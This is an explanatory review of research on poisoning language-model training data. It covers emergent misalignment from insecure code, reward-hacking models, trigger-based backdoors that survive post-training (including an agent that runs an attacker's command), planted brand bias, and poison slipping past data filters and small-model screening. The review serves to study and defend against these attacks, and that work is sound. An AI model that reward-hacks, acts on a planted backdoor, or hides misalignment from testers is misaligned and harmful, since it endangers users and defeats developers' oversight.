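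The remaining 0.41% is small, about 10 answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). It still suggests that the conversations had not completely undone the training. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also kept some misalignment in coding contexts, and DeepSeek's persisted after about 43,000 conversations.

The order of training seems to matter a great deal. Mixing 6,000 insecure programs with 10,000 conversations would make a dataset with 37.5% insecure code. Mixtures with smaller and larger shares than that left GPT-4o misaligned in more than a fifth of its answers in the coding format. Training on the insecure code first and the conversations last left far less misalignment. This supports the usual practice of putting the most carefully checked data at the end.

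Repair was less successful in Anthropic's reward-hacking models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on conversations removed the misalignment on tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

Good data from the affected context may therefore be necessary. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmless, sensible advice, such as recommending that scientists keep and share research data. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, and up to 31.2% of their answers to privacy questions were misaligned. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help, but adding good answers to privacy questions did. A developer worried about flawed code should include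 good answers to coding requests in the repair data, not just polite conversation.

Choosing the good data carefully also helps. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that randomly chosen good examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent. They got better results with examples that an aligned model predicts well and deliberately misaligned models predict badly. Many of these were refusals, and training on them made the model incoherent on ordinary questions, so the researchers left them out. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is still a form of mixing, which can hide misalignment.

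### When clean data makes poison stronger

So far, clean data has reduced misalignment or confined it to certain prompts. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which flawed data has almost no effect until it is mixed with clean data.

Their experiment on misalignment involves inoculation prompting, a defence that Anthropic has used in training Claude. Developers who expect bad behaviour in the training data add an instruction to behave that way. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

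With the grading instruction present, the model trained only on the flawed examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the training examples were flawed and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% with the grading instruction but stayed at 4.5% with the ordinary assistant instruction.

Every training set had 970 examples, so the more misaligned model was trained on only 194 flawed examples, a fifth as many as the other. Longer training can't explain the difference, because all the models trained for the same number of steps. However, the researchers reported each model at its most misaligned point, which inflates the rates a little. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method.

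A harmless version of the experiment shows a much larger effect. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Fresh copies of the model never answered in German after training on 5,000 of these lists. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copies answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no effect.

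### Why contrast ties the behaviour to the cue

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a statistical method that splits an outcome into contributions from several features and penalises large contributions. Here the outcome is how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and the features are the task (the kind of request and the form of the answer) and the cue, such as the name Michael.

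Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and L the part it attributes to the cue. A flawed example contains both and shows the full behaviour, which counts as 1. A clean example contains the task without the cue and shows none of it. Ignoring random noise, the regression makes this total as small as possible:

nₚ(1 − t − L)² + q·n꜀·t² + a·t² + c·L²

Here nₚ is the number of flawed examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value of q says how closely the clean tasks match the flawed ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The penalties a and c measure how much the model resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the cue. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c, because the model represents a whole task far more strongly than a single name. The solution for L is:

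L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

With the invented values a = 1 and c = 10, attributing the whole behaviour to the task carries a penalty of 1, and attributing it to the cue carries a penalty of 10. After training on 20 flawed examples and no clean ones, the model mostly attributes the behaviour to the task, and L is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 10), or about 0.09. An ordinary question to the finished model may contain the cue but not the training task, in which case the model shows about 9% of the behaviour and looks almost unaffected.

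Adding 99 clean examples of the same task makes attributing the flaws to the task wrong in 99 more cases. The penalty for that explanation rises from 1 to 100, while the penalty for attributing them to the cue stays at 10. L rises to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.63, even though the flawed examples haven't changed, because the clean ones rule out the easier explanation.

| Flawed examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the cue (L) |
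|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | None | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 9, same task | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 99, same task | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 99, unrelated | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 99, same task | 0.02 | 0.16 |

In this model, using fifty times as many flawed examples makes almost no difference without clean examples to compare them with, and unrelated clean data doesn't help the model find the cue. Clean examples that contained the cue would have the opposite effect, because attributing the flaws to the cue would then be a mistake too.

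Clarke and colleagues treat the comparison between a language model and a two-feature regression as a hypothesis, and it fails in some cases. For example, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, learned to answer Michael in German when trained on 50,000 or more flawed lists and no clean data.

### When the effect occurs

The effect appears only if the flawed examples contain a cue that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

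The effect also depends on the clean data resembling the flawed data. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% when the clean data was the model's own answers, 9.7% with Alpaca's general instructions, 8.8% with ordinary coding requests, and 6.0% with school mathematics, which was no higher than with flawed examples alone. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

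The effect also requires enough flawed examples. When they were so rare that a batch (the group of examples used for each update to the model) contained fewer than one on average, adding more clean data usually weakened the effect.

Finally, the flawed data has to be weak by itself. Risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B misaligned without clean data, and the researchers found no case in which clean data was needed to produce the misalignment. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions instead confined it to prompts with the cue. In one comparison, about half of the answers to prompts with the cue were misaligned, compared with at most 5.4% of answers to prompts without it. Insecure code also misaligns GPT-4o by itself, so clean data seems more likely to hide that misalignment than to cause it.

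### Flawed code among good code

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on helpful conversations and on code from the web, some of which is insecure. The GPT-4o results suggest that the assistant could pass the usual alignment questions and a test of truthfulness, then give harmful answers to the many customers who use it for programming. A tester who doesn't know about the flawed data is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers these answers, as Dubiński and colleagues note. Watching the toxic persona feature might give an earlier warning, since the feature responded when only 5% of the data was flawed.

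A real dataset would contain plenty of good code, but all the code in Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures was insecure, so code itself could serve as the cue. Wang and colleagues did mix secure and insecure code, but they asked ordinary questions, so their 75% threshold may not apply to questions in a coding format. No one seems to have published a test that combines secure and insecure training code with coding-format questions.

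If good code surrounds the flawed code, the model needs some other way to tell them apart. The flawed programs might share the habits of the language model that wrote them, as Poison Fountain's reportedly would. The contrast with good code could then lead the model to link bad behaviour to those habits. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where data came from, though they haven't tested this. If the flawed programs have nothing in common, good code may only dilute them.

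This also makes poisoned data harder to find. A developer might test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone, find no effect and approve it. In the reward-hacking experiment, a developer using that test would have missed most of the misalignment that appeared after mixing in clean data.

All of this depends on flawed code being able to misalign a model, and no one has tested that for code that merely fails to work. The experiments also measured little about competence beyond TruthfulQA, so they don't show whether a model with hidden misalignment writes worse programs.

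The language-model experiments all fine-tuned finished assistants, usually on thousands of examples, so extending their results to pretraining is an inference. Flawed data made up at least several percent of the mixtures that left GPT-4o misaligned in a coding format, while poison on the public web would be a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus. Dubiński and colleagues argue that conditional misalignment is still a realistic risk, because any flawed data that developers miss is always mixed with good data. The closest parallel is their repair experiment, which trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on good conversations. Afterward, 0.41% of its answers in the coding format were misaligned. But GPT-4o had already learned to act as an assistant before it was trained on that code, and a model in pretraining has not.

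## What poison in the pretraining corpus leaves behind after post-training

Most of the experiments so far added flawed data to a finished assistant. Poison published on the web mainly enters earlier, through the pretraining corpus, and the developer then trains the model further on carefully chosen examples, preferences and rewards. To find out which effects of the poison survive, researchers have to pretrain a model on poisoned text and then post-train it normally. This is expensive, so only a few groups have done it, and their models are much smaller than commercial ones.

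### Four kinds of poison in an early experiment

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models on example conversations and on preferences, both of which included safety data.

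The researchers poisoned separate models with four goals in mind. Three of the attacks used a trigger. The fourth was meant to give the model a bias that needed no trigger, such as always favoring one brand of printer or saying that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest.

| Goal | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
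| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Biased or false comparisons | No | Survived |

The poisoning failed at the goal closest to misalignment, which was to make models give unsafe answers when a harmful request contained the trigger. The poisoned models gave such answers about as often as clean ones did, but they often broke down into incoherent text, so the poison had left a trace. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complex as a coherent harmful answer. The models had been trained on only about 5% of the usual data, and the largest averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for a fully trained model of the same design. A stronger model might keep such a backdoor. Backdoors survived safety training in an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, but that team had planted them by fine-tuning.

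None of the four kinds of poison significantly changed the benchmark scores. This is unsurprising, since three were meant to stay hidden until the trigger appeared and the fourth affected only a few comparisons.

The biased comparisons are hard to classify as a loss of either competence or alignment. A model that says Europe is larger than Africa has lost a piece of knowledge, while one that recommends a printer because someone planted praise for it is no longer serving its user. The researchers also measured only which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, so the results don't show how often it would have generated the biased one on its own.

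### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the study that encouraged supporters of Poison Fountain. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. Each corpus also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

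A hundred poisoned documents had no clear effect, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

This is a serious result for security, but it is no evidence that 250 documents can make a model generally worse. By design, the poisoned models wrote gibberish only after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. Souly and colleagues were studying an attacker who wants to keep the model's abilities intact so that nobody notices the backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain's members want a model that performs worse for everyone. Anthropic describes the experiment as a test of simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, which is more modest than how some of the people who cite it describe it.

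The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. They did test how further pretraining on clean text affects another backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. They compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why the speed varied.

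In the 2024 experiment, the gibberish backdoor clearly survived post-training when 0.001% of the corpus was poison. That is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in the 250 documents. This suggests that a very small amount of text can leave a lasting backdoor, though perhaps not quite as little as 250 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's strength depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model scored about the same on standard benchmarks as it did after clean fine-tuning.

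### A backdoor that survived training with rewards

Neither experiment trained its pretrained models with rewards, which developers now use heavily to improve coding. Hu, Hu and colleagues added this step in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then used clean examples, preferences and rewards to train each model as an agent that does tasks by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to create a backdoor that made the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger.

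The largest model did so at least once in 32 tries in 92.7% of the triggered tests. That doesn't mean it obeyed the attacker 92.7% of the time. If each try independently has a probability p of setting off the backdoor, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)³²

When p is only 8%, the measure comes to 93%. It still makes sense for security, because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The result depended heavily on the trigger, and with a different one the figure was 10.5%.

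Post-training did almost nothing to remove the stronger backdoor. The rate was 92.0% after training on examples, 91.3% after preferences and 92.7% after rewards. The poison didn't noticeably lower competence either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After training with rewards, the poisoned models produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

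Without the trigger, the poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and ran it in at most 0.06% of tries on tasks that resembled the triggered ones. A developer who tested only ordinary tasks would therefore find a normal, competent agent.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger, the rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. In single runs with the weaker trigger, cutting the share of poison in the corpus from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the rate from 20.0% to 0.8%.

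This backdoor makes a model dangerous to its user without making it broadly misaligned. The researchers measured whether the agent ran the planted command and how well it did its work. They did not measure whether it gave harmful advice or lied in other situations.

### A bias that mostly disappeared

Poison without a trigger can behave very differently. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and then trained them on clean example conversations.

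The score is how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the chosen brand than to the same answer with the brands swapped. The table shows how many points higher the score was in models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% than in clean ones.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After post-training | Share of the bias kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
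| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

All the models picked up about the same bias in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in post-training. The largest model scored 54.0% after post-training, close to the 50% expected of a model with no preference. Using a hundredth as much poison made surprisingly little difference at that stage. The smaller dose raised the largest model's score by 11.2 points after pretraining and by 2.3 after post-training.

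The trend with model size is the reverse of the one for the agent backdoor, but the comparison is rough because Graf and colleagues tested smaller models, used no preferences or rewards in post-training, and measured probabilities instead of actions. Their result seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which biased comparisons survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. So the evidence doesn't show that post-training always removes a bias that has no trigger.

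### Why clean data removes some poison and not other poison

Clean data contradicts a broad change in behaviour but says nothing about a rare trigger. Suppose, as a great simplification, that a model learns how often each behaviour follows each kind of request. The probability of the flawed behaviour is then:

p = b / (b + g)

Here b is the number of poisoned examples of that kind of request and g is the number of clean ones. If 250 poisoned documents contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, g is zero and p is 100%. If the corpus were twenty times as large, p would still be 100%, because none of the added text would contain the trigger.

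Now suppose the 250 documents are buggy functions for copying files, and the corpus contains 99,750 correct ones. The model would write a buggy version 0.25% of the time. If the corpus grew twentyfold with no more buggy functions, this would fall to about 0.01%, and a saboteur would need 5,000 buggy functions in total to bring it back to 0.25%. In this simplified picture, how far general behaviour changes depends on the poisoned documents' share of the relevant data, even though whether a trigger works depends on their number.

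Real models don't simply count examples, or 100 documents would have worked as well as 250 in the gibberish experiment. But a fine-tuning experiment supports the basic distinction. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes training Google's Gemma 3 on answers to everyday questions, some of them written by another model that had been told to love Catholicism. The experiment measured how often the trained model named Catholicism as a favourite, without any trigger. Doubling the poisoned answers from 2,000 to 4,000 made little difference when the dataset also doubled, from 5,000 to 10,000, which kept their share at 40%.

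Draganov and colleagues point out that this differs from the result with 250 documents. The two experiments also differ in the behaviour they planted and the stage of training, so the trigger may not fully explain the difference. A better test would plant the same behaviour with and without a trigger, and separately vary the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data.

The brand experiment fits the explanation less well. Presumably, few ordinary example conversations compare Citroën with Renault, so they can't have contradicted the planted claims often. Perhaps they taught the models to answer comparisons in a more balanced way, or moved them so far from the style of the web text that the planted opinions no longer appeared. No one seems to have tested either possibility.

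If the explanation is right, buggy code without a trigger should be among the easier kinds of poison to remove, because correct programs counteract it throughout pretraining and rewards for passing tests do so again afterwards. This would not hold for code whose flaws always come with some recognisable feature that good code lacks. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found is an intermediate case, since training on good conversations counteracts harmful behaviour in conversation but not in a coding format.

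### How much text a poison rate represents

A poisoning rate such as 0.1% represents much more text in a commercial model's pretraining corpus than in an experiment's. The table converts the rates used in these experiments to tokens. The larger corpus is about the size of the one used to pretrain K2-Horizon.

| Poison rate | In 100 billion tokens | In 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 billion | 150 billion |
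| 0.1% | 100 million | 15 billion |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 1.5 billion |
| 0.001% | 1 million | 150 million |

The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 15 billion tokens would be about 9 million documents, all of which would have to get past the developer's filters. If every page were that long and none were discarded, the 100,000 pages in the example for the *Miasma* crawler trap would total about 168 million tokens, or roughly 0.001% of the larger corpus.

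If only the number of poisoned documents matters, those 100,000 pages would be more than enough for a simple trigger, which might need only 250, but they would be tiny as an attempt to change how a model writes code in general. Even if poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the effect might be modest. Code made up 6.9% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so buggy code equal to 0.1% of the whole corpus would be about 1.4% of the code. On the rough assumption used earlier, that bugs appear in the output about as often as in the training code, one or two more programs in every hundred would be buggy before post-training corrects any.

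Whether a saboteur could poison 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is disputed. Zhang and colleagues think it is practical. Graf and colleagues estimate that planting comments wherever web pages accept them could affect about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, whereas Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. But a saboteur would have to plant comments on an enormous number of pages to reach 0.13%. The passages in their simulation also averaged fewer than 40 words, so they would make up a much smaller share of tokens than of documents.

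The simulation also provides some of the evidence about filters that is missing from the debate about Poison Fountain. The researchers inserted the biased passages into copies of real web pages and ran them through filters from the Olmo 3 project. Of the pages whose planted text survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The filters therefore discarded most pages of both kinds but barely distinguished the poisoned ones from the ordinary ones. The passages were fluent prose, so the result may not apply to code.

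Stronger filters don't necessarily help. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data before training, including one that used a language model, given a full description of the attack, to look for suspicious answers. None reliably removed the effect. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, a much higher proportion than a saboteur could expect to achieve in a pretraining corpus.

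### Text about good and bad AI

Backdoors and brand preferences are narrow behaviors. The best evidence on broad alignment comes from Tice and colleagues, who added invented documents about AI to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These documents made up about 1% of the data, ten times the highest poison rate in the agent and brand experiments. Before post-training, models made misaligned choices 45% of the time without the added documents, 9% with documents about well-behaved AI, and 51% with documents about badly behaved AI.

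The team then gave all the models the same post-training, using example conversations and preferences. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time compared with 34%.

The harm from the bad documents did not last through post-training. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, a saboteur who floods the web with stories about evil AI could make assistants slightly better behaved.

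The invented documents affected the base models more when the team added them only near the end of training, and some of the models trained late on documents about bad AI were still more misaligned after post-training. A saboteur can't choose when a model is trained on a web page, and a developer who saves its most carefully selected text for the end, as the Olmo 3 team did, makes it harder for poison from the open web to arrive late.

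After post-training, the models trained on the good documents averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven benchmarks than the ordinary model. The model trained on them throughout pretraining had the lowest average, 45% compared with 49% for the ordinary model. The gap was 11 points on easy science questions (74% compared with 85%) but only 2 points on MMLU (51% compared with 53%). The team did only one run of each kind, so part of the difference may be chance. These models became better aligned and possibly a little less competent, which is the reverse of what a saboteur risks with insecure code.

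Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later fine-tuned them on narrow harmful data.

### How easily later training overrides documents

Other researchers have found that the effects of such documents are less durable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. In their summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason in post-training and bring no clear improvement on more realistic tests. But studies by Anthropic researchers found that some effects survive training with rewards.

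Baines and colleagues also ran their own experiments on models with up to 110 billion parameters. In the main one, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained a base model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter. After ordinary instruction training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive.

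When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had shaped its behaviour. The researchers then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, and repeated the fine-tuning. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

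A few clear examples in post-training can outweigh a great deal of earlier text. This is reassuring about poison on the open web, but worrying for a company that fine-tunes on data it hasn't checked, since those few examples could be bad ones. The experimental setting is artificial, the researchers ran most versions only once, and they expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

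### The missing experiment with buggy code

No one appears to have put deliberately buggy code in a pretraining corpus, post-trained the model normally and then measured both its competence and its alignment. The backdoor experiments measured competence after poisoned pretraining, but their poison was designed to leave competence intact. Tice and colleagues measured both competence and alignment, but their documents were about AI and contained no buggy code.

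In a smaller experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a dialect called Python 4 with eight odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on a few hundred to about a thousand examples, most of them correct programs, which demonstrated only four of the rules. The models' programs worked more often afterwards, but their use of the other four rules declined at every model size. Bad coding habits from pretraining might fade in the same way if the post-training examples don't repeat them. But the models had read explicit descriptions of Python 4's rules, whereas they would learn bugs from the many files in which programmers repeat them.

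Flawed pretraining data might also do harm that appears only later. Askin and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data in their artificial language showed the misaligned version of each task, then fine-tuned the models on a narrow misaligned task. For a hard task, more misaligned data in pretraining increased the later spread of misalignment to other subjects, from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the trained subject. By analogy, a model pretrained on flawed code could seem well aligned after post-training and still be easier to misalign by accident. But even the lowest share of misaligned data was 32.5%, far more than any saboteur could supply.

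Askin and colleagues say that repeating this test in natural language would take too much computing power at the scale needed for meaningful results. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and a proper test would need several such models. Small models need far less, and the largest one in the brand experiment took about nine hours to train on four machines. But an experiment on a model that small would prove little if it found no harm to alignment, because the model would write few working programs with or without the poison, and insecure code has caused broad misalignment mainly in much larger models.

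Hu and colleagues raise the open question of whether poisoned pretraining could make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Their own backdoor only required the model to reproduce a fixed command. Adding suitable flaws to many different programs would require the model to apply a general habit in new situations, which Poison Fountain's code would also have to teach it to do.
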